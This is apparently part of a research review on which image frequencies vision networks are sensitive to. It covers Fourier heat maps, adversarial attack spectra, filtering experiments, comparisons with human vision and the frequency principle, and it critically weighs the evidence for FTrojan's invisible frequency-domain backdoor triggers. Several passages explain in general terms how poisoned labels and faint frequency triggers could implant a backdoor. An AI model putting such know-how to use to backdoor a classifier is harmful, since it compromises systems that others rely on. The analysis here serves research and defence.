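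Other training choices also change which frequencies a network is fragile to. In *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022) froze trained networks and gave each image frequency an adjustable weight. They looked for the smallest weights that left the network's loss unchanged, so the frequencies that remained were the ones it needed. Adversarial training shifted the weights towards low frequencies, though more for some stripe directions than for others. Training on randomly rescaled images also shifted them towards low frequencies, but training on rotated images shifted them towards high ones. The tests used greyscale images from only five ImageNet classes.

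More recent work uses heat maps mostly to compare training methods. *FastDINOv2* (2025) describes a label-free training method that controls which image frequencies the network is trained on first. Compared with ordinary training, the method lowered error most for low-to-middle frequencies but raised it for part of the middle-to-high range.

In *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026) studied networks after removing 90% of their weights. With three existing methods of choosing which weights to remove, error rates at low frequencies rose by 9% to 12% of their original values. At high frequencies, they rose by about 4% with two of the methods and 15% with the third. The smaller increases may partly be due to error rates that were already too high to rise much further. If the full network already gets 80% of the images wrong at some frequency, removing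 weights can raise its error rate by at most a quarter.

### The fog exception

If frequency explained everything, training on noise with the same spectrum as fog should make a model better at handling fog. Yin and colleagues tested this with what they call fog noise. They gave each wave a random strength, matched to the typical strength of fog at that frequency, and added the waves together. Training on this noise did reduce the errors caused by single low-frequency waves. But accuracy on actual fog fell at every severity:

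| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training (accuracy in %) | 96 | 95 | 94 | 91 | 74 |
| Training on fog noise (accuracy in %) | 91 | 87 | 81 | 72 | 46 |

They hypothesize that high and low frequencies play unequal roles in photographs. Since most of an image's energy is at low frequencies, a model can learn to ignore high frequencies much more easily than low ones. They also point out that accuracy drops faster when they remove low frequencies from images than when they remove high ones. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, add that random changes to low-frequency components destroy the usual statistics of natural images.

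This could explain why robustness at low frequencies is hard to achieve. It is less clear why the same training made the model handle low-frequency waves better but fog worse. One possible reason is that a spectrum shows how strong each wave is, but not how the waves line up with one another or with the image. Random noise and fog can have the same average spectrum and still look quite different. A model's response to single waves therefore does not reliably predict its response to other patterns, even at the same frequencies.

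### Which frequencies adversarial attacks use

Researchers can also use an attack to find the most damaging small change to an image and then examine the change's frequencies. Yin and colleagues did this with projected gradient descent (PGD), averaging the spectra of the changes over all successful attacks.

For the normal model, they report "higher concentrations in the high frequency domain" in the text but describe the changes as "uniformly distributed across frequency components" in the caption. These descriptions are mostly compatible because the text makes the comparison "relative to the statistics of natural images". By that standard, a flat spectrum, such as that of random pixel noise, counts as high-frequency. For the adversarially trained model, the changes were mostly at low frequencies and had a spectrum similar to that of natural images.

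Yin and colleagues argue that JPEG compression cannot be a reliable defence, because the heat map shows weaknesses at almost every frequency and an attacker could search for errors at low ones. Some researchers had proposed this defence on the assumption that attacks depend on high frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports a search for low-frequency errors in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. PGD succeeded 79% of the time when limited to low frequencies and 82% when limited to high ones.

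Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, applied low-pass filters to finished adversarial examples. As the filters let more frequencies through, the accuracy of CNNs on CIFAR-10 first rose to around 40% because useful detail returned, then fell to zero because the attack's middle and high frequencies returned as well. For vision transformers, the low and middle frequencies of the attack already caused much of the loss in accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering as a defence for CNNs, but 40% is far below normal accuracy, and the attacks were not designed to counter the filter.

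Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, found that the energy of attacks on ImageNet CNNs rises towards high frequencies. However, they added up the energy of all waves with about the same number of cycles, whatever their direction. There are more such waves at high frequencies, so the total would rise even if every wave had the same energy.

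Their main experiment tested whether shifting a network's sensitivity also makes it more robust. Among networks trained to imitate human brain responses to images, those with more of the attack energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98. They then trained other networks to favour this band by scrambling the remaining frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. The sensitivity of these networks shifted as intended, but they became less robust. Training networks in a similar way to favour low frequencies helped only a little. Two models can therefore have similar frequency profiles for different reasons, and the profile alone does not explain how well they resist attacks.

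### Measuring sensitivity from gradients

A heat map requires a separate test for every wave. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, obtain a measure for all frequencies at once from the input gradient, a grid of numbers that describes how fast the loss changes when each pixel changes slightly. Writing an image in terms of its Fourier coefficients is a change of coordinates. If the transform is unitary, meaning that it preserves total energy, the chain rule implies that the Fourier transform of the gradient is the gradient with respect to those coefficients:

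$$\nabla_{x_F}L=\mathcal F(\nabla_x L),\qquad x_F=\mathcal F(x)$$

They average the gradient over the colour channels, transform it, and square the size of each coefficient to get its power $P(u,v)$. The sensitivity at frequency k is the share of the power in a ring at distance k from the centre, leaving out the constant component:

$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}P(u,v)}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}P(u,v)}$$

Suppose the gradient for a row of four pixels is 3, −1, 1, −3. Its total energy is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. The constant pattern contributes nothing, the two one-cycle patterns contribute 2 each, and the two-cycle pattern contributes 16. So 20% of the model's sensitivity is at one cycle and 80% is at two cycles.

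Krishnamachari and colleagues averaged this measure over 1,000 images for each model. The result depended strongly on the data set:

- **CIFAR-10:** Normally trained models were most sensitive to high frequencies.
- **SVHN**, a collection of photographed house numbers: They were most sensitive to low frequencies.
- **ImageNet:** Sensitivity extended over most of the spectrum, with a peak in the middle.

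Rings at higher frequencies contain more coefficients, so even a flat gradient spectrum would appear to favour fairly high frequencies. This could exaggerate the CIFAR-10 result, but it cannot explain the contrast with SVHN, whose images are the same size. Heat maps confirm the difference. With v = 4, a ResNet-50's average accuracy over all waves fell from 94.9% to 31.5% on CIFAR-10 but only from 96.4% to 77.4% on SVHN. The SVHN model made most of its errors at low to middle frequencies.

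Sensitivity also varied with architecture. On ImageNet, most of the convolutional networks had similar profiles, but InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies, and a vision transformer was sensitive to both middle and high frequencies. Adversarial training made low frequencies the most important on every data set, and training with Gaussian noise had a smaller effect in the same direction.

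Krishnamachari and colleagues also used the measure during training, adding a penalty on the share of the gradient's power outside a chosen band. When they favoured the middle band on CIFAR-10, average accuracy on images disturbed by single waves rose from 31.5% to 54.3%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.9% to 90.6%. The heat map changed in line with the gradients, so the two methods seem to measure related properties.

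The two measures are not interchangeable, though. A gradient describes the effect of an extremely small change, whereas the heat map's waves are large. The shares also don't show overall sensitivity, so a very fragile model and a very robust one can have the same profile. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the spectra of PGD attacks closely match their measure, but this is expected because PGD follows the gradient.

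Two studies also found that sensitivity depends on the data. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the spectra of attacks suggested that a normally trained ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) examines simple CNNs that learn without labels, by matching altered versions of the same image. The frequencies these networks were most sensitive to formed a ring with artificial fractal images and a diamond with CIFAR-10 images. The theory predicts the general shape from the images' power spectrum.

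### Reacting to a wave and learning it

Part of a network's sensitivity comes from what it has learned. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured a network's margin, the smallest change within a narrow band of DCT frequencies that flips its answer. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while on CIFAR-10 they were more even.

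The ImageNet result appears to contradict Yin and colleagues, who found that disturbing the lowest frequencies reduced accuracy the least. The results probably differ because the tests do. A heat map is made by adding the same wave to every image, while the margin is found by searching for the most effective combination of waves for each image. A network can still classify an image correctly after an arbitrary low-frequency wave is added, but misclassify it when the low-frequency disturbance is designed for that image.

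To find out whether the data or the architecture was responsible, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in all the images and trained the same kinds of networks on the result. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins largely moved to the high frequencies. They also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, and a network trained on these filtered images became almost insensitive to high frequencies. So did a network first trained on the full images, after a few extra rounds of training on the filtered ones.

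This is the most favourable evidence in the sensitivity literature for FTrojan's claim. It indicates that CNNs react to high frequencies in CIFAR-10 at least partly because they have learned useful features there. But those features belong to real classes and can combine many waves, whereas a frequency trigger is a faint, fixed change added by the attacker. The swap also shows that networks can learn from frequencies to which they had shown little sensitivity, since networks that hardly reacted to high frequencies in ordinary ImageNet pictures learned to use them once those frequencies held the information. Fully connected networks likewise were robust to single waves in one of the experiments on convolution, yet learned hidden low-frequency patterns in another.

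A network can make errors on an image simply because it differs from the training data. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, trained networks on correctly labelled images with a random wave added to each colour channel. They report that such waves disrupt the normalisation layers, which rescale values using averages and variances recorded during training. Some of the errors in a heat map may therefore come from input outside the range seen in training, rather than from any feature the network detects. They gave the altered images their own normalisation layers, and the training made the networks more robust to common corruptions.

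Their networks were trained on images with added waves and correct labels, so they learned to give the right answer despite the waves. A backdoor attacker also adds waves to training images, but changes the labels so that the network learns to respond to the waves. A heat map made before training would be the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to predict which response the network will learn.

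A heat map also shows only how often the model is wrong, not which wrong labels it gives. If a wave made a CIFAR-10 model label every image "frog", the error rate would be 90%, because a tenth of the test images do show frogs. If the wave made the model guess at random, the rate would be about the same. Only the first response resembles a backdoor, and a backdoor has to produce it with a far weaker signal. Yin and colleagues' heat maps are good evidence that trained CNNs react to unfamiliar waves at many frequencies, but not that a CNN can learn to tie a chosen label to one of them.

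## What networks can recognise from low or high frequencies alone

A heat map shows how a network copes with an extra wave. To find out which frequencies a network uses, researchers remove part of the spectrum instead and check whether it can still classify the image. Two of the papers that FTrojan cites did this, and at first glance they disagree. Yin and colleagues report that networks can classify about half of ImageNet's test images from high frequencies alone. Of the four networks that Wang, Wu and colleagues trained on high frequencies, two did no better than guessing and the best reached only 20%. The two teams used different test images, and the meaning of a score depends on that choice:

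| Training images | Test images | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | One part of the spectrum | The network already draws on that part |
| One part | The same part | The part holds enough information to learn the classes |
| One part | Whole | Rules learned from the part still work when the rest of the image is present |

### Splitting an image in two

Wang, Wu and colleagues split an image x by drawing a circle of radius r around the centre of its Fourier transform, where the average brightness sits. The coefficients inside the circle form the low-frequency part $x_l$, and the others form the high-frequency part $x_h$:

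$$x_l=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(M_r\odot\mathcal F(x)\big),\qquad x_h=x-x_l$$

Here $M_r$ is a grid with 1s inside the circle and 0s outside, and ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. The same steps apply separately to each channel of a colour image.

For a CIFAR-10 image, r = 12 puts 441 of the 1,024 coefficients in the low part. Under the inverse-square law, these hold roughly seven eighths of the energy, even excluding the average brightness. To a person, the low part looks almost identical to the original, and the high part is barely perceptible.

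Wang, Wu and colleagues present eight CIFAR-10 test images, including a truck, a cat, an airplane and a ship. A ResNet-18 CNN trained on whole images classified each original and its high-frequency part correctly but got the low-frequency part wrong, the opposite of what a person would do. They selected these eight to illustrate the effect, so the images show that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

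### A trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Wang, Wu and colleagues use examples like these to argue that a network cannot always be both accurate and robust. In their definition, a network is robust at an image x if it gives the correct label to every image within a distance ε of x. They make two assumptions:

- **A1:** People perceive only $x_l$, while a CNN perceives both $x_l$ and $x_h$.
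- **A2:** For the network in question, there is an image x to which it gives a different answer than to $x_l$.

The corollary is that there is an image x at which the network cannot be both accurate and robust, whatever the measure of distance, as long as ε is larger than the distance from x to $x_l$. If the network labels x correctly, then by A2 it labels $x_l$ incorrectly. Since $x_l$ is within distance ε of x, the network is not robust at x.

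This argument is valid, but it does not depend on frequency, because it works equally well if we replace $x_l$ with any other image that gets a different answer. It does not use A1 either. A1 only explains why a wrong answer on $x_l$ is a fault, since people would give $x_l$ the same label as x.

The result is also weak evidence about small disturbances, because $x_l$ can be quite far from $x$. Suppose the brightness of an image has a standard deviation of 50 levels and its high part holds an eighth of the energy. Removing the high part typically changes a pixel by about 18 levels. Wang, Wu and colleagues' own adversarial training allowed changes of at most 8 levels per pixel.

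Finally, A2 can be false for a network with a different design. Yin and colleagues' low-pass model for CIFAR-10 first deletes all coefficients outside a central 15 by 15 square. If we split images with the same square, $x$ and $x_l$ are identical after this step, so the model always gives them the same answer. A network for CIFAR-10 can therefore avoid this weakness, but its accuracy falls by about four points.

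### Training and testing on the same part

Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered images and tested them on images filtered the same way. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy. Classifiers given only the lowest frequencies scored above 30%, even though the images looked like simple blobs of colour. Classifiers given only high frequencies scored about 50%. People could hardly see anything in the high-frequency images, so Yin and colleagues had to subtract each image's mean pixel value and divide by its standard deviation to print them.

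Each score depends on where the filter cuts, so the two scores do not imply that high frequencies are more informative than low ones. A milder low-pass filter, which kept a square of 45 by 45 coefficients out of 224 by 224, removed 96% of the coefficients but reduced accuracy only from 76.2% to 70.8%.

Of the experiments in FTrojan's four citations, this one comes closest to showing that a CNN can learn from patterns people cannot see. But the fine detail of a photograph is much richer than a fixed trigger, and these networks had nothing else to learn from. A network trained on complete images could learn from the rest of the image instead of the trigger.

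Yin and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by other researchers that did include such competition. In a "cheating" version of MNIST, the position of a single pixel indicated the digit. Networks trained on these images performed poorly when the pixel was removed, although the digits were still visible. However, the cue was a pixel rather than a wave, and every training image contained one.

High frequencies are more useful than low ones for some tasks. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained a modern CNN, ConvNeXt-Tiny, on a million images from each of three large web collections to tell which collection an image came from. The network was right 79.2% of the time with only the frequencies above a radius of 40, and 70.4% of the time with only those below it. It was right 82.0% of the time with whole images, and guessing would give 33.3%.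 The filtered images were in greyscale and the whole ones in colour, so lost colour may explain part of the gap between their results.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the network relied on traces of file compression, which can differ between collections. They passed the whole images through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, which should weaken such traces. Accuracy fell only to 77.4%. They did not combine this test with the high-pass filter, so compression may still matter more for the high frequencies on their own.

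Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, applied a similar test to larger, more recent models. These are vision transformers that developers train once on huge image collections and then reuse for many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learn by matching images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone. Bensaid and colleagues left the models unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on their outputs, with 16 labelled images per class. They removed all frequencies below 32 cycles per image from both the training and the test images. Averaged over 11 data sets, the results were:

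| Model | Accuracy from high frequencies (%) | As a share of accuracy on whole images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 56.1 | 65 |
| DINOv2 | 49.5 | 60 |
| SigLIP | 44.7 | 54 |
| CLIP | 36.7 | 49 |

Unlike Yin and colleagues' classifiers, these models had not adapted to filtered images, so their ordinary features must already contain much high-frequency information. Bensaid and colleagues suggest that models trained with captions keep less of the fine detail that distinguishes similar classes, such as types of aircraft.

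### From one part to whole images

Wang, Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on either the low-frequency or the high-frequency part of CIFAR-10 images, rescaled to the usual range of pixel values, and tested them on whole images. A network trained on whole images scored 85.6%.

| Radius r | Coefficients in the low part | Accuracy after low-frequency training (%) | Accuracy after high-frequency training (%) |
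|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49 | 61.7 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 197 | 71.5 | 9.2 |
| 12 | 441 | 75.2 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 795 | 77.1 | 12.8 |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. The networks trained on high frequencies reached between 94% and 99% on their own training images. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the link between low frequencies and labels is much more "generalizable". They use this to explain why networks learn low frequencies first when the labels are correct but not when the labels are shuffled, which a later section covers.

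These scores are compatible with Yin and colleagues' 50%, because they come from networks tested on images very unlike their training images. The mismatch was much worse for the high-frequency networks. At r = 12, the low part of an image has roughly seven times the energy of the high part. For a network trained on the low part, whole test images therefore add only a little extra detail. For a network trained on the high part, they add low-frequency content with about seven times the energy of the detail it was trained on, plus the average brightness. Rescaling increased the mismatch, because it amplified the fine detail in the training images but not in the test images.

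The table is therefore good evidence that rules learned from high frequencies alone fail on whole images. It does not show how much information the high frequencies contain. To measure that, Wang, Wu and colleagues would also have had to test the same networks on filtered images.

It is also weak evidence about triggers, because a backdoored network trains on whole images and learns from the start to find the trigger among strong low frequencies.

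### Whole-image networks and the noise objection

Wang, Wu and colleagues also trained RetinaNet, a standard object detector, on whole images from the COCO collection. An object detector has to find each object in a photograph, draw a box around it and name it. They tested RetinaNet on 5,000 images, both whole and split at r = 128 into low- and high-frequency parts. The usual score, mean average precision, combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. It was 35.6% on whole images, 27.5% on the low-frequency parts and 10.7% on the high-frequency parts.

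The detector could therefore recognise objects to some extent from either the low or the high frequencies alone, but it did much better with the low ones. Part of the fall from 35.6% to 27.5% is unsurprising, because blurring makes small objects hard for people to recognise too. More surprisingly, in 1,684 images the detector recognised some objects better after the high frequencies were removed. Wang, Wu and colleagues inspected these images and saw no obvious reason for the improvement.

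Wang, Wu and colleagues concluded that CNNs use more than random noise when they respond to the high frequencies of an image. To test whether the networks were only reacting to camera noise, they used singular value decomposition, which writes a grid of pixels as a sum of simple patterns ranked by strength. Dropping the weakest patterns is a common way to remove noise. If noise explained the eight CIFAR-10 examples, splitting images into strong and weak patterns should have produced many similar cases, but they found far fewer.

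They give no counts, so it is hard to judge how much this control shows. The experiments that train and test on the same part answer the sceptic better. A network could not sort new images into a thousand classes with 50% accuracy if it saw only random noise, because noise contains no information about the class.

### Is there a general high-frequency bias?

Earlier studies don't firmly establish that CNNs are biased towards high frequencies. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that these studies chose their cutoffs by hand and often ignored how unevenly photographs fill the spectrum. Abello and colleagues instead divided the spectrum into rings whose coefficients had the same total size, leaving out the average brightness. They then trained networks on whole images, removed one ring at a time from the test images,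 and recorded the loss of accuracy.

They tested three families of CNN (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on four data sets. They used five rings each for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which have small images, and ten each for the other two, whose images were 160 by 160 pixels. Those two were a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals and VGGFace2, a collection of faces.

The results depended mainly on the data. On CIFAR-10, removing the third or fourth ring did more damage than removing the lower ones, and on SVHN the same was true of the second or third. On ImageNet, the lower rings mattered most. This was mostly true on VGGFace2 as well, though for some networks the second ring mattered slightly more than the first. The architecture changed how much damage the removals did but hardly changed the shape of the curve, and depth made little difference.

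Abello and colleagues also divided each loss of accuracy by the mean squared change in the pixels. Middle to high frequencies mattered most by this measure on every data set. The two measures differ because high-frequency rings contain weak coefficients, so removing them barely changes the image. The second measure would matter to an attacker who wants to do a lot of damage with a small change. Abello and colleagues conclude that the evidence for or against a high-frequency bias is not clear-cut, that "mid-frequency" would be a better name for what they found, and that it may have more to do with the data than with the networks. This agrees with Godfrey and colleagues, whose theory ties a network's sensitivity to the spectrum of its training images.

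Image size may account for part of the difference between data sets. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so the highest frequency along a row is 16 cycles. The mild low-pass filter that Yin and colleagues used on ImageNet keeps frequencies of up to 22 cycles in each direction. High frequencies in CIFAR-10 are therefore low frequencies in ImageNet, and Bensaid and colleagues' high-pass filter would remove all of them. Claims about "high frequencies" from CIFAR-10 experiments may not hold for larger photographs, even if the networks are the same.

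*Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) reports a bias in the other direction, with CNNs exploiting high frequencies much less than low and middle ones. This is compatible with the evidence that CNNs can use high frequencies, since a network can use one band and still rely more on another. The paper attributes the bias to how much energy the images have at each frequency and how consistent each class is at that frequency.

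Large pretrained models also differ in how they use low frequencies. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) tested them on images without the lowest frequencies, using classes that differ mainly in texture. CLIP lost much of its accuracy and could not make up for it with higher frequencies. DINOv2's accuracy rose, which suggests that low frequencies had been causing errors. DINOv3 did not show this bias towards low frequencies. The paper attributes this to DINOv3's size, about ten times that of the DINOv2 model, but the two also differ in training data, which may be part of the reason.

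Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, tested whether a model's internal values can be used to predict how much energy an image has in each frequency band. They took 10,000 images each from ImageNet and COCO, divided the spectrum into 12 bands, and fitted a linear formula that predicts each band's share of the energy from the values at a given layer. In two CLIP models and DINOv2, the predictions improved from the first layer to the middle of the network, then got worse towards the output.

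CLIP and DINOv2 are not explicitly trained to track these energies, but a simple linear rule can partly recover them from what the networks compute. A backdoor needs a similar rule to pick out a trigger's frequencies. Kitessa and Zhao's result does not guarantee that a trigger would be as easy to recover, because the energy in a whole band varies greatly between photographs, while a frequency trigger changes a few coefficients by a small amount.

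### Comparison with people

A hidden trigger works only if the network detects something that people miss. Karantzas and colleagues used their method for finding the frequencies a trained network needs on single images as well. A few frequencies were enough to preserve the network's answer, but images reduced to these frequencies looked like abstract textures that people could not recognise. When they removed these frequencies and kept the rest, people could still recognise the objects, but the network's performance fell by about 45%.

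The method uses the correct label to select frequencies for each image, so it might find a combination that produces the right answer by chance. The fall in performance is more convincing because it indicates that the network depended on the missing frequencies. However, Karantzas and colleagues tested only one type of CNN.

In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks would make more human-like mistakes if images lacked fine detail. They used a benchmark in which people saw distorted images for a fifth of a second and sorted them into 16 categories. The benchmark measures agreement by error consistency, which is 1 if two observers get exactly the same images wrong and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

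| Observer | Error consistency with people | Share of choices based on shape, not texture (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96 | 72 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, original images | 0.28 | 60 | 78 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, blurred images | 0.37 | 96 | 72 |

The blur was a Gaussian filter with a width of 2.5 pixels, and the model had no extra training. The middle column comes from images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Wolff and colleagues also used an algorithm to search for the filter that maximised agreement, and it too found a low-pass filter, with a consistency of 0.38.

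They attribute this to the human eye and early visual system, which weaken fine detail, especially when an image appears only briefly. A filter based on published measurements of human contrast sensitivity worked almost as well as the best blur, with a consistency of 0.365. Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy to the human level, which makes higher agreement possible. But random extra mistakes would not have raised the agreement, so the model must have been using detail that people did not use in a fifth of a second.

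People differ from networks even with unlimited viewing time. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues had 14 people and 76 networks sort ImageNet pictures into 16 categories. They converted the pictures to greyscale, reduced the contrast to 20%, and added noise confined to one of seven frequency bands. They estimated how much noise in each band reduced accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. The curve's width measures the range of frequencies at which noise interferes with recognition.

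For people, the frequency range was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. For networks, the width varied from 2.30 octaves (a factor of about five) to 5.98 octaves (a factor of more than sixty). A vision transformer had the narrowest range among the networks, and a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples had the widest. More adversarial training widened the range, even as it made networks more resistant to attacks.

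This test, like a heat map, measures reactions to added patterns. Subramanian and colleagues note that adding noise and removing frequencies give different results in people, so the widths do not directly show which frequencies people or networks need. The widths do show that noise at some frequencies, both above and below the human range, can disrupt a network while leaving people largely unaffected.

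The human results also complicate Wang, Wu and colleagues' assumption that people perceive only low frequencies. People are typically most sensitive to noise at 28 to 56 cycles per image, finer than anything a 32-pixel image can contain. If people barely notice the high frequencies in a CIFAR-10 image, the likely reason is their low contrast rather than their fineness. FTrojan's triggers on such small images must therefore be invisible largely because they are weak, and a network has to detect that same weak signal.

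## The frequency principle and the order in which rules are fitted

The other two papers that FTrojan cites are about training rather than images. Xu and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a target function and recorded which response frequencies the networks fitted first. In the simplest example, the input is a single number x and the target is sin(x) + sin(2x). Early in training, the network's output is close to sin(x), and the faster wave, sin(2x), appears later. This tendency to fit low frequencies first is the frequency principle, which other researchers call spectral bias.

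Networks can fit slower waves first even when faster ones are stronger, so strength alone does not determine the order. In the companion paper, *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, Xu and colleagues used the target sin(x) + 2 sin(3x) + 3 sin(5x), rounded to multiples of 2. The network fitted the slowest wave first and the fastest last, although the fastest was the strongest. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) found the same order with a sum of ten waves of 5 to 50 cycles, whose strength rose from 0.1 for the slowest to 1 for the fastest.

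A network can take much longer to fit high frequencies than low ones. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) trained a network on a target that combined a wave of 4 cycles with one of 14. The network matched the slower wave after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) but needed about 22,000 to match the whole target.

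### Measuring the order in an image classifier

The full Fourier transform of an image classifier is too large to compute. For MNIST, even two frequencies for each of the 784 pixels would give 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations (about 10²³⁶). Xu and colleagues therefore used two substitutes for it.

One is to measure frequency along a single direction, the first principal component $p_1$ of the training images. Let $y_j$ be 1 if image $x_j$ belongs to a chosen class and 0 if it does not, and let $h_j$ be the network's output for that class. The transform of the labels along this direction, and the network's relative error at frequency k, are

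$$\hat y_k=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}y_j\,e^{-2\pi i k\,(p_1\cdot x_j)},\qquad \Delta_F(k)=\frac{|\hat h_k-\hat y_k|}{|\hat y_k|}$$

Xu and colleagues tracked the relative error between the network's outputs and the labels at a few frequencies where the labels had a clear peak. For example, if the labels have a coefficient of 0.20 at some frequency and the outputs have 0.15, the relative error is 25%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the error fell first at the low frequencies and then at progressively higher ones. They saw similar behaviour for other classes and directions.

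A few directions cannot represent a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the other substitute covers all directions at once but only separates "low" from "high". By the convolution theorem, averaging a function over nearby inputs weakens its high frequencies. Xu and colleagues replaced each image's label with a weighted average of the labels of all training images, giving more weight to images with similar pixel values:

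$$y_i^{\text{low}}=\frac{\sum_j y_j\,G(x_i-x_j)}{\sum_j G(x_i-x_j)},\qquad G(x_i-x_j)=e^{-|x_i-x_j|^2/(2\delta)}$$

The high part is the remainder, $y_i^{\text{high}}=y_i-y_i^{\text{low}}$. Suppose an image has label 1 and weight 1, and only two other images are close enough to affect the average. Each has weight 0.5, and their labels are 1 and 0. The low part of the first image's label is then (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.75, and the high part is 0.25. With a larger δ, the average includes more distant images, so the low part keeps fewer frequencies. This step smooths the labels across the collection of images and does not blur any image.

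They split the network's outputs in the same way and computed

$$e_{\text{low}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i|y_i^{\text{low}}-h_i^{\text{low}}|^2}{\sum_i|y_i^{\text{low}}|^2}},\qquad e_{\text{high}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i|y_i^{\text{high}}-h_i^{\text{high}}|^2}{\sum_i|y_i^{\text{high}}|^2}}$$

If the principle holds, $e_{\text{low}}$ should stay below $e_{\text{high}}$ during training for different values of δ. The tests covered these combinations:

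| Data | Network | Loss | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | Cross-entropy | One direction |
| CIFAR-10 | Small CNN | Cross-entropy | One direction |
| MNIST | Fully connected | Mean squared error | Label averaging |
| CIFAR-10 | Small CNN | Cross-entropy | Label averaging |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16, a much deeper CNN | Cross-entropy | Label averaging |

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between output and target, while cross-entropy penalises assigning a low probability to the correct class. The low-frequency error fell much faster than the high-frequency error in every test that used label averaging.

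When δ is very large, the low-frequency part of every label is close to the class average of 0.1. A network that starts with roughly equal probabilities for all ten classes matches this before any training, so results for smaller δ are more informative.

Xu and colleagues also checked that the method could detect the opposite order. If a network fits low frequencies first, its output should approach the averaged labels and then move away from them, and the turning point should come later when the averaging keeps more frequencies. The networks, including VGG16, showed this pattern, but an artificial fit constructed to approach its target from high to low frequencies did not.

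The table has only fully connected networks for MNIST and only CNNs for CIFAR-10, so it cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. In the companion paper, Xu and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 10,000 images from each collection, with mean squared error as the loss, and measured frequency along the first principal component. All four combinations of network and data fitted the low-frequency peaks first. Xu and colleagues found the same order on one-dimensional targets, in networks with one to tens of hidden layers and with three versions of gradient descent.

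### Why low response frequencies come first

The explanation that Xu and colleagues give starts with a single neuron. It multiplies its input x by a weight w, adds a constant b, and applies an activation function, here tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The size of the neuron's Fourier transform at frequency k is

$$\frac{\pi}{|w|\,\sinh\!\big(\pi k/(2|w|)\big)}$$

which falls roughly as $e^{-\pi k/(2|w|)}$ once k is large compared with w. With w = 1, the component at frequency 2 is a fifth of the component at frequency 1. With w = 0.5, it is only about 1/23. A smaller weight stretches the curve, and a gentle slope contains little high-frequency content.

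The squared error is a sum over frequencies, just as the energy of the four-pixel row was a sum over patterns. Each frequency therefore makes its own contribution to the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. For a parameter θ of this neuron, the size of that contribution is approximately

$$\left|\frac{\partial L(k)}{\partial\theta}\right|\approx A(k)\,e^{-\pi k/(2|w|)}\,F(\theta,k)$$

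where A(k) is the error that remains at frequency k, and F varies much less than the exponential when w is small. At first, low frequencies dominate the gradient because of the exponential. As training removes their error, A(k) shrinks at those frequencies, and the next ones start to matter.

Xu and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one input, one hidden layer and tanh neurons. When the input weights lie within a small enough distance r of zero, the lower of any two frequencies in the target has the larger gradient for every parameter in at least a fraction $1-Ce^{-c/r}$ of cases, where c and C are positive constants. This fraction approaches 1 as r shrinks. The theorem therefore describes only the start of training from small weights.

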